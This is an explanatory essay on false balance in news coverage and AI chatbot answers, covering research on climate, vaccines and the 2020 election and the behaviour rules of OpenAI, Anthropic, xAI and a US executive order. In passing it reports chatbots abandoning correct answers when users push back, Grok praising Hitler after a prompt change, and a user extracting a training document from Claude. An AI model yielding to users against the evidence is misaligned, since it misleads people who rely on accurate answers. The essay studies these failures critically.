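# Should AI models balance views on settled factual questions?

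## False balance in the news and in AI answers

False balance means presenting two positions as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Media researchers accused newspapers of it in their coverage of climate change and of a supposed link between vaccines and autism. Critics now make the same charge against AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers have to choose how a chatbot should answer when the evidence has settled a factual question but politicians and voters still dispute it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its choice in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In Executive Order 14319, the US government set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy.

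A balanced answer to the question "Are humans causing climate change?" might read: "People disagree about this. Many scientists blame carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, while others point to natural cycles in the sun and the oceans. Both sides have evidence, and the debate goes on." An answer that follows the evidence might read: "Yes. Greenhouse gases from human activity, mainly the burning of fossil fuels, have caused most of the warming since 1950, and natural cycles cannot explain it. Researchers are still working out how much warming lies ahead. How governments should respond is a political choice."

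The balanced answer misleads by giving two explanations equal space, which implies that they have equal support. Much of what it says is true, since people do disagree and some do point to natural cycles. The evidence-based answer uses proportionate weight, meaning that it gives each view space and credence according to the evidence for it. It still includes natural cycles, explains why they are rejected as the main cause, and covers the part of the science that remains open.

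Neutrality means not favouring any side of a political dispute. It differs from proportionate weight, which depends on the evidence. The two standards are usually compatible, but they conflict when a political camp adopts a factual claim that the evidence contradicts, because an accurate answer will then disappoint that camp even if it wasn't intended to take sides.

The last sentence of the evidence-based answer also separates factual questions from value questions. "Should governments tax carbon?" is a value question, one about what is good or what should be done, which evidence alone cannot answer. Evidence can help estimate how far a tax would cut emissions, but somebody still has to weigh costs to people now against harm to people later. "Are humans causing climate change?" requires no such value judgment. It is a settled question, meaning a factual question on which the evidence is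 strong enough that informed, careful people no longer have good reason to hold the contrary view. A question can meet this definition even if many people still hold the contrary view, and it is hard to decide when a question does.

### The charge against the newspapers

Reporters had respectable reasons for balance. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes the media scholar Robert Entman, who wrote that balance "aims for neutrality" by giving legitimate spokespersons on both sides of a dispute roughly equal attention. Balance also saves work, because a reporter on deadline who lacks the training to check a scientific claim can quote an opponent instead. Boykoff and Boykoff took their hypothesis from the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who had argued that equal weight is a basic safeguard in political and social reporting but causes trouble when reporters apply it to science.

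To test this, they searched four newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*) for "global warming" from 1988 to 2002. They excluded editorials, columns and letters, which left 3,543 news stories, and sampled 636 by taking every sixth story in date order. They then sorted the stories by whether each presented only the case that humans contribute to warming, presented both views but stressed the human contribution, gave the two roughly equal attention, or presented both and stressed the doubts.

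Of the 340 stories in the sample that addressed the question, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations alone explained the warming. Another 35% gave both views but stressed the human contribution, an approach Boykoff and Boykoff judged closest to the scientific reports of the time. About 6% stressed doubts about the human contribution, and about 6% presented only the human contribution.

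Coverage grew more even-handed while the scientific case was getting stronger. In 1988 and 1989 most stories stressed the human contribution to global warming. Balanced stories overtook them in 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN-sponsored body that assesses climate research, published its first report. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the shift to the politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptical spokespeople who became regular sources.

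Their second measure, which covered what to do about warming, is weaker evidence. Of 367 relevant stories, 78% gave roughly equal attention to courses of action ranging from voluntary to mandatory. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate and mandatory action. In Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), the journalist John Fleck accepted that the press had a false-balance problem but objected that the paper confused scientific findings with what ought to be done. His objection holds, because whether to make emission cuts compulsory is largely a value question and Gelbspan himself recommends balance on such questions, so only the 53% figure supports the charge.

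That figure is also old. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues, including Maxwell Boykoff, noted that other researchers kept citing the 2004 paper as proof of a current problem. They coded coverage from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of 2,662 articles on the causes of climate change, 2,397, or 90%, represented the science accurately, and 150, under 6%, were falsely balanced. Another 113 played down or denied the human role. The two samples are not strictly comparable, since the later one covers more countries and includes letters and editorials, but these differences don't easily explain such a large drop. Several historically conservative papers, including Canada's *National Post* and Britain's *Daily Mail*, were significantly less accurate than the rest.

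*Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (Dixon and Clarke, 2013) tested whether balanced coverage misleads readers, using the vaccine scare that followed a 1998 paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield. Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four kinds of news article: claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, claims against it only, claims for it only, or something unrelated. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism. They were also more likely to think that experts were divided, and in the statistical analysis this belief accounted for the effect on certainty. Readers seem to have taken the presence of both sides in the article as evidence that experts disagreed.

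Dixon and Clarke ran a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, published as *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013). Those who read the balanced article were less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. Students' stated intentions may not predict what parents do at a clinic, and each experiment tested only one article. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the format.

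### What changes when a chatbot answers

An early example came from Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that searches the web and summarises what it finds. In May 2024 the information researcher Jutta Haider asked it about *Climate: The Movie*, a film that denies human-caused climate change. Copilot described it as a documentary offering "a different perspective on the climate change debate" and linked to places to watch it (Haider, 2024, *AI-Powered Web Search Gives Climate Deniers and Conspiracy Theorists Free Rein*). The summaries of such films often paraphrased the promoters' material, but they were better when the film had a Wikipedia article. Haider's spot checks were informal, and the systems have changed a good deal since. The checks still illustrate how a summary of the web leans towards promoters when they have written most of what is online about a topic.

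On broader scientific questions, the same dependence on available text tends to help. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that chatbot answers will mostly reflect mainstream science, because the mainstream dominates the internet in technical fields. The paper warns, however, that chatbots' fluency gives an impression of expert authority that most people have never before met in a machine. That impression matters more because the user usually sees only one reply. Someone who read a falsely balanced story in one newspaper could come across a better one in another, and McAllister and colleagues found enough difference between newspapers to give readers a real choice. Chatbot users can look elsewhere too, but chatbots are convenient because users don't have to.

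Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same story for everyone, a chatbot also writes its reply for the person asking. This allows for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even against the evidence. In a study by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models tested gave way when researchers disputed their correct answers about climate, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for three small open models. When users expressed doubt in the same message as their question about climate, vaccines or evolution, none of the models resorted to false balance, and one asserted the climate consensus more strongly. The different methods probably explain part of the difference in results, since disputing an answer already given puts more pressure on a model than expressing doubt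 while asking the question. Cheon's other results support this explanation, as two of the three models became less firm on established facts over five turns of increasing scepticism about climate. On vaccines, one model's rebuttals of myths weakened even within a single exchange.

Thousands of editors once made separate decisions about balance, but a handful of companies now make them for chatbots, and a single instruction can change a great many conversations. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that language models could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Prompting a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote them. Developers can therefore do a lot of good with little effort, but users depend on them to do it.

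### What users take from the answers

Two studies give some idea of how much these differences matter in practice. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, equal to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to get information about politics or current affairs.

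They then ran an experiment with 1,147 people, covering climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale, researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison. Research raised belief in the true statements and lowered belief in the false ones, by nearly the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, and search engine users took about 20.

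In the statistical model, research improved the separation of true from false by 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues treat the two tools as practically equivalent. However, the interval extends beyond the ±0.05 range they had defined in advance as negligible, so the data are compatible with a modest advantage for either tool.

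A second trial, with 1,711 people, compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed afterwards. This is somewhat reassuring about sycophancy, at least for short sessions in one country with models that nobody regarded as extreme. Participants moved somewhat towards progressive views after doing research, equally with chatbots and with search, so a shift in users' opinions does not by itself show that a chatbot is biased.

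*Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) examined whether people believe what a chatbot tells them. US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate, then rated how credible they found the claims and the replies. Characteristics of the user mattered most. People gave higher ratings if they already accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, were already familiar with ChatGPT or were younger. A positive tone and richer content were also associated with higher ratings, but these correlations may reflect the kind of conversation that sympathetic users have. The results suggest that people who don't already accept the consensus are the most likely to doubt an accurate answer.

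### Three positions

Defenders of stating what the evidence shows argue that someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism may be deciding whether to vaccinate a child. That person wants to know what is true, not what range of opinions exists. If Dixon and Clarke are right, presenting both sides as equally credible hinders the person's judgment by falsely suggesting that experts are split, an error the reader can't detect from the text alone. Equal treatment also favors the side with the weaker case by making it look as strong as the other. Haider goes further and wants AI companies to treat climate denial as an existential threat and to change how their systems rank and moderate content.

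Others think a chatbot should present the main views and let users judge. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, a reply to the 2004 newspaper study, accused Boykoff and Boykoff of "making a case for censorship". The institute had a stake in the matter, as they had named it among the industry lobby groups that influenced US climate policy. A better argument for the position is that users can check an answer that sets out the rival claims and the reasons for and against them, and so have a chance to notice the developer's mistakes, whereas they have to take a bare verdict on trust. Wang's results suggest that a verdict may also have little effect on people who distrust its source. And the British experiment gives some grounds for confidence in users, since people who searched for themselves learned about as much as those who used a chatbot. Presenting the main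 views doesn't require giving each one equal space. Defenders of this approach disagree with the first camp about how much of the argument a short reply should include and how well a layperson can weigh technical evidence.

A third group distrusts whoever declares a question settled. Its members may accept every finding of climate science and still object, because whoever has the power to settle one question will use it on the next, perhaps with worse judgement or under political pressure. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began stating on its website that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, as The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* reported. A chatbot instructed to follow official health agencies would have changed its answer that day. Experts can also extend their authority from facts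 to policy, as Boykoff and Boykoff did in a small way when they treated mandatory emission cuts as part of the scientific consensus. With chatbots, a few companies that no voter chose hold this power. The difficulty for this group is that a chatbot must still reply, and even giving both sides equal weight requires somebody at the company to judge that the evidence is even.

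## How to tell whether a question is settled

Since somebody has to judge the evidence, developers need a way of doing so that outsiders can check. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Separate the factual part of the question from the value part. "Should schools require the measles vaccine?" asks both what the vaccine does and how far a state may compel parents.
2. State the factual claim narrowly enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. "Vaccines are safe" covers too much to test, but "the measles vaccine raises the risk of autism" does not.
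3. Ask what evidence or institution could settle the claim. For a disease it may be a large study, and for an election a count of the ballots.
4. Judge how strong that evidence is and how independent its sources are. Ten papers that reuse one set of data add little to the first.
5. Say what remains open, including nearby questions that people often confuse with the settled one.

Political arguments tend to be about slogans that combine several claims, some well established and some not. Unless each claim is stated separately, someone can make a settled claim look doubtful by pointing to an open one, or make an open claim look certain by pointing to a settled one.

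### Reason, experts and public opinion

Teachers faced this problem before chatbot developers did. In 1981 the philosopher of education Robert Dearden proposed that a matter is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. Michael Hand called this the "epistemic criterion" and defended it in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). On his account, teachers should leave a question open only if the evidence and arguments leave more than one answer reasonable. If only one answer is reasonable, they should teach it as true, because presenting a settled question as open makes it harder for pupils to learn to believe things for good reasons.

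The epistemic criterion is the right standard but gives no way to tell when a question meets it. A parent convinced that a vaccine caused their child's autism also thinks that reason supports this belief. Hand also applies the criterion to moral questions, which evidence alone cannot settle. In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) rejected two of Hand's main arguments and defended the criterion for what he calls "momentous propositions".

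Public reason liberals also object on political grounds that the criterion should be limited to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, replies that this restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in trying to avoid them. Whoever is right, the objection applies more strongly to governments than to companies, because users can leave a chatbot more easily than pupils can leave a state school.

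People who can't check the evidence themselves usually rely on expert consensus. Few people can check climate models, but most can find out whether the experts who check them agree. Agreement is strong evidence when experts working independently reach the same conclusion and any of them could have made a career by overturning it. It is weaker when they repeat one another, and it carries no special authority on what a society should do. A consensus can also be wrong. Doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was a major cause.

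The extent of public disagreement is a poor guide to whether a question is settled. Some people deny the Holocaust, but that does not make it doubtful. If public disagreement were the test, anyone with enough money to stir it up could make a settled question look open. The test would also miss open questions that the public has never heard of. Emily Robertson, a philosopher of education, distinguishes disputes between experts and much of the public from disputes among experts alone, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. Climate change involves both kinds of dispute.

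### Human influence on the climate

The narrow claim is that human activity has caused most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Its best estimate was that people had warmed the planet's surface by 1.07°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. It estimated that the sun and volcanoes had changed the temperature by between −0.1 and +0.1°C.

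Several independent kinds of evidence support the conclusion that humans are warming the climate. Laboratory experiments show that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and the chemical signature of the carbon added to the atmosphere indicates that it came from fossil fuels. Satellites and weather balloons show the upper atmosphere cooling while the lower atmosphere warms. Greenhouse gases produce that pattern, whereas a brighter sun would warm both layers.

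How much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause is less settled. Scientists express it as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, and its likely range is 2.5 to 4°C. Eventual warming is roughly the sensitivity times the number of doublings, or S × log₂(C/C₀), where C₀ is the starting concentration and C the new one. A rise from 280 to 420 parts per million is about 0.58 of a doubling, which gives roughly 1.5°C at the low end of the range and 2.3°C at the high end. The difference matters a great deal for planning, but humans contribute to warming at every value in the range. The range can inform climate policy, but choosing a policy is still largely a question of values.

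US agencies have departed from the IPCC's account since 2025, though not all of them have contradicted its central finding. On 29 July 2025 the Energy Department published a review by five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science, whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had selected. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that models exaggerate the warming and that the economic damage is smaller than commonly believed. More than 85 scientists accused them of using evidence selectively in a rebuttal of over 400 pages. The department has since disbanded the group, and a federal court found a breach of transparency law, according to a court motion quoted by Menton (2026), a blogger who opposes the motion, in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*.

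In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to regulate emissions from new vehicles. It rescinded that finding on 12 February 2026, with effect from 20 April (Jones, 2026, *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules*). The EPA had relied on the five researchers' draft when it proposed the change. In the final rule it argued instead that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate vehicle emissions over global climate change, and that doing so would be futile anyway. Both arguments could succeed even if the IPCC's finding were entirely true, so a chatbot should not treat the rescission as evidence about what causes warming.

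The case is before a federal appeals court in Washington. As of mid-August 2026, the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes a further round of repeals and notes that courts may not accept a complete retreat.

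A change to the EPA's website came closer to contradicting the science. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that the agency had removed fossil fuels from its page on the causes of climate change but kept natural processes. The agency offered no new measurements to justify the change.

### Vaccines and autism

The best-known version of the claim that vaccines cause autism concerns the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In a 2019 study, Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children born between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of new diagnoses in vaccinated children divided by the rate in unvaccinated children, was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates, so the result is compatible with no effect and hard to reconcile with an increase of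 more than about 2%.

Because parents chose whether to vaccinate, the two groups could differ in other ways, so Hviid and colleagues adjusted for known risk factors. They also found no increase in autism among vaccinated children who had an autistic sibling or other risk factors. Much other research supports this finding. Since 1998, researchers in seven countries have carried out 40 high-quality studies covering 5.6 million people, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

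None of this settles whether vaccination should be compulsory. Someone can fully accept the Danish result and still object to school mandates on grounds of liberty. A supporter of mandates needs more than the absence of a link to autism, including evidence about how measles spreads and a view on when the state may override parents.

*Autism and Vaccines* (2024), a web page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reported no links between any vaccine ingredients and autism. The CDC rewrote the page on 19 November 2025 and now argues that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" breaches the Data Quality Act, a law on the accuracy of federal information, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism.

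Researchers cannot run a study showing that one thing does not cause another, Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, told CBS News, but she said that science had still answered the question. Studies can, however, set an upper limit on how large an effect could be, and the Danish limit for MMR is very low.

The CDC has a better argument about the other vaccines given to babies. It cites a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine, which found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The CDC acknowledges that reviews of MMR found no association, with "a high strength of evidence". An accurate answer can say that scientists have tested MMR for a link to autism far more thoroughly than some other vaccines. But a shortage of studies on a vaccine is not a reason to think it causes autism.

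Many of those other vaccines contain aluminium salts, and a 2025 Danish study of 1.2 million children found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from that exposure. The CDC accepts this overall result but points to a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to 2018. Researchers who examine many conditions in many subgroups should expect some alarming figures by chance, so a single one should be replicated before anyone treats it as a finding.

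Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) noted that other pages on the CDC and Food and Drug Administration websites still reported no link between vaccines and autism after the change. Even a chatbot told to follow federal agencies could therefore have given either answer.

*Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the CDC changed its autism statement again in July 2026 but kept the claim that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. On 10 August President Donald Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines. The order does not mention autism, though Trump publicly blamed vaccines for its rise. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that by then the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy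 Jr., had spent more than a year looking for the causes of autism without producing evidence of a link to vaccines.

### The 2020 election

"Was the 2020 election fair?" mixes several questions. Some, such as how easy postal voting should be, concern values. Two are factual: who won under the law, and whether fraud changed the outcome.

Certification establishes who won the 2020 presidential election. All 50 states and the District of Columbia certified their results, the electors gave Joe Biden 306 votes to Donald Trump's 232, and Congress completed its count on 7 January 2021. Winning a presidential election is partly a legal status, like being married, so the claim that Biden won is true largely because the legal steps were completed correctly.

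Certification alone cannot show that there was no fraud, but fraud could have given Biden his majority only by changing the result in at least three of the six closest states. Officials in Georgia, where Biden's final margin was 11,779 votes, counted about five million paper ballots by hand and then ran a machine recount, and Biden won every count. Trump's campaign paid for a recount of Wisconsin's two largest Democratic counties, which added 87 votes to Biden's lead. A contractor hired by Arizona's Republican-led Senate recounted Maricopa County and found a slightly larger Biden lead than the official one.

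The courts provided another check. *Lost, Not Stolen* (2022), a report by a group of prominent conservatives, reviewed 64 cases brought by Trump and his supporters. Judges dismissed 20 before a hearing on the merits, and the plaintiffs withdrew 14. Trump's side won only one of the remaining 30, and it involved far too few votes to change the outcome. The often-repeated figure of more than 60 defeats therefore overstates how often judges weighed evidence of fraud, but 30 hearings and repeated recounts still tested the result extensively.

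In election disputes, legal procedure plays the role that consensus plays in science. Nobody can rerun an election, and outside researchers cannot freely inspect secret ballots held by local officials. Courts and recounts give the losing side access to evidence, a strong incentive to find errors and a chance to appeal. Witnesses can be punished for lying, and the decision-makers have differing interests. Georgia's Republican secretary of state certified Biden's win, and judges Trump had appointed ruled against him. The main difference from science is that legal disputes over an election must be resolved by inauguration day, so a court can dismiss a case for missing a deadline. That kind of dismissal settles who takes office but does not establish whether the allegation was true.

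Some questions remain open, such as whether officials in certain states had the authority to change voting rules during the pandemic. Some individuals also committed fraud. The Associated Press looked for cases in six battleground states and found fewer than 475 potential ones, far too few to change the result.

The White House now takes the opposite view. In a memorandum of 9 April 2025, Trump accused Chris Krebs, the government's former election-security chief, of wrongly denying that the 2020 election was "rigged and stolen", and cited election malfeasance and weaknesses in voting machines. On 6 January 2026 the White House published a web page repeating the claim that the election was stolen. Later that month the FBI seized 2020 ballots from Fulton County, Georgia. New evidence from those ballots would deserve the same consideration as any other evidence. But the memorandum and the web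 page only repeat an allegation that recounts and courts had already tested, and no court has overturned a state's certified result.

### When a closed question reopens

Critics of classifying questions as settled argue that the label is itself contested, and their best example is the origin of COVID-19. In February 2020 a group of scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. The letter did not disclose that one of its organisers, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In February 2021 Facebook said it would remove claims that the virus was man-made. In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both a natural spillover and a laboratory accident remained viable, President Biden ordered an intelligence review, and Facebook dropped its ban.

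The origin of COVID-19 is still an open question. Genetic evidence and the clustering of early cases around a Wuhan market favour a natural origin, but nobody has identified an infected animal that started the outbreak. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory-related origin more likely, with low confidence. In April the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June a World Health Organization advisory group found that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin, but it could not exclude a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the records the group requested.

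If Facebook had applied the five steps honestly in 2021, it would not have treated the matter as closed. Public argument often confused "man-made" with "leaked from a laboratory", though a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory freezer. The records that could have settled the matter were unavailable, and some of the scientists offering reassurance had a stake in the answer. Still, people at the platforms presumably believed they were following the science, and a procedure that works in hindsight is of limited use if people applying it under pressure make the same mistake again.

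The usual reply is that a model can allow for error without giving opposing views equal time. It can say how sure it is and why, name the evidence that would change its answer, and revise the answer when that evidence arrives. Facebook, for example, could have avoided both a ban and false balance in 2021 by saying that many virologists favoured a natural origin for COVID-19 but that the evidence was incomplete.

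Stating confidence in one side improves on giving both sides equal weight only if the developer's confidence is reasonably well founded. Forecasters often grade a probability by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. Giving both sides a 50% chance always scores 0.25. A model that states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475 on average, which is far better. But if its 95% answers are right only 60% of the time, it scores about 0.36, which is worse than equal weight. Those answers must be right 72.5% of the time to match equal weight.

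Developers can check this on questions whose answers eventually become known. The origin of COVID-19 may never be known, and developers are most likely to share a blind spot with the experts they consult when a question is disputed. The reply also leaves open how much evidence is enough to call a question settled. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this depends on how bad a mistake would be, which makes the threshold partly a value judgement. People who agree on every study can still disagree about how bad it is to reassure parents about a dangerous vaccine compared with frightening them away from a safe one.

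Openness to revision can become an excuse for never reaching a conclusion. The CDC's promise to update its autism page as new science arrives sounds humble, but it would be more convincing if the agency had also said what result would lead it to conclude that vaccines do not cause autism.

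## What developers and the US government tell models to do

Developers can't examine the evidence for every question a user might ask, so they write general rules and train their models to follow them. A model's answer on a disputed fact therefore depends partly on how those rules are worded. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published such rules, and the US government has set conditions for the models it buys.

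### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers balance mainly in a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". The version of 27 October 2025 separates factual questions from moral ones. A model asked whether the Earth is flat should draw on reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights such as genocide and slavery, which a model should plainly call wrong.

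OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. The first, in December 2025, mainly added principles for users under 18. The second, on 18 August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions such as "Why do vaccines cause autism?" Neither announcement mentions a change to the rule on objectivity, though both refer to other small edits.

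The rule is less clear on topics with "multiple perspectives". There, OpenAI wants a model to give the strongest arguments for each position and to divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Counting acceptance as well as evidence changes the answer when a claim is much more popular than the evidence warrants. Suppose a third of the public believes a claim that has a 1% chance of being true. A model that weighted acceptance and evidence equally would give the claim about 17% of its answer, while a model that went by evidence alone would give it 1%. These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI gives no such formula.

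It also matters whose acceptance counts. Specialists' views usually follow the evidence, so counting only specialists would make the two standards nearly the same. OpenAI comes closer to counting only specialists by favouring views "supported by reliable sources", but it doesn't define a reliable source. The lack of a definition mattered less when the CDC and the medical societies agreed about autism.

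OpenAI also tells models to avoid "false neutrality" and excessive qualification when there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". This is the closest the Spec comes to a rule against false balance. To apply it, somebody must first judge whether the opposing view has enough support to be "valid", and OpenAI offers no procedure for doing so. The two examples that follow are moral questions rather than factual ones, and OpenAI wants a plain yes to both. One is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and the other is whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war.

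OpenAI allows models to explain that a theory has no factual support, but not to condemn it wholesale or "try to persuade the user". In one example, a user says the Earth is flat. The model replies that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere, and when the user mentions the flat horizon, the model explains why ships disappear hull first. In another version, the user just insists that the Earth is flat. The approved reply is that the scientific consensus is that it isn't, "but I'm not here to persuade you!"

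This restraint does little harm when the subject is the shape of the Earth. It can do more harm when a parent is about to refuse a measles vaccine and the model drops the subject after one sentence. OpenAI lets users ask for persuasion, as in its example "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." The model may also stop arguing, but OpenAI forbids it to change its position on an objective question just to agree with the user.

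None of the examples in the October 2025 text covers climate change, vaccines and autism, or the result of an election. The closest is a question about Tiananmen Square. OpenAI wants the model to describe the 1989 massacre and the Chinese government's censorship of it directly, which does show that a government's objection is no reason to be vague. OpenAI also approves one answer that would be false balance in any other setting. When a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the model may reply that some people believe in it and some don't, because a child could be listening.

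Users and outside developers can override most of this. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority and gives the objectivity rule "user" authority, so either group can set it aside. In one example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model argues that side without telling the user why. Affirmative action is largely a value question, but the rules against lying and factual error have the same low rank. A developer could therefore try to build a chatbot that argues that vaccines cause autism, and OpenAI's separate usage policies would be a bigger obstacle than the objectivity rule. In ChatGPT, OpenAI forbids third-party customisation that would undermine "users' ability to form informed opinions".

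OpenAI's models do not always follow these rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, and it changed the Spec in response to some disagreements. It did so on the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Surveys are better suited to choices about values and tone than to deciding which factual claims are settled.

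### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, in which it compares Claude's role to that of a judge or civil servant who serves people on every side. Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, meaning those on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so, even if some people won't like it. Anthropic states that even-handedness does not excuse false balance, and it gives the shape of the Earth as its example of a clear case.

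Under Anthropic's rule, unlike OpenAI's, a claim doesn't get more space just because it is popular. Anthropic still has to decide who counts as informed. It partly addressed this in an earlier training document, which it acknowledged after a user extracted the text from a Claude model in late 2025. In that document, Anthropic asked Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicted with official scientific or government bodies. This instruction helps when an agency departs from the evidence, as the CDC did on autism, but it also lets a model reject an agency's sound position because the model reasoned badly.

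Elon Musk's company xAI publishes the system prompts for its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In a prompt from May 2025, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on the social network X, and xAI deleted that instruction.

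"Well substantiated" is a reasonable test, and a model that applied it strictly would not say that vaccines cause autism. The weakness of the Grok prompts is that they give more guidance on which sources to doubt than on which to trust. "Mainstream authority" could mean the CDC or the researchers whom the CDC now contradicts.

Published prompts also show only part of how a company shapes its model. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study from the Washington research institute Brookings, describes an exchange from July 2025 in which a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the reply idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The version he released the next day named low fertility instead. The question depends heavily on values, so neither answer is simply true or false, but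 Musk could have changed a factual answer just as quickly.

### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It requires the heads of federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first principle is truth-seeking. Models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

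The second is ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one such dogma. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

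Neither principle requires balance. A model that gave equal space to the claim that the sun causes modern warming would arguably breach the first principle, because its answer would be inaccurate. On its face, the order is closer to requiring that models weigh views in proportion to the evidence than to requiring equal space for each.

The White House's executive order gives three examples of AI bias, all about race or gender. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races. A third said a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Spec contains almost the same nuclear question, and both OpenAI and the White House want models to answer that misgendering would be acceptable in that case. The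 order's examples and principles don't mention climate, vaccines or elections.

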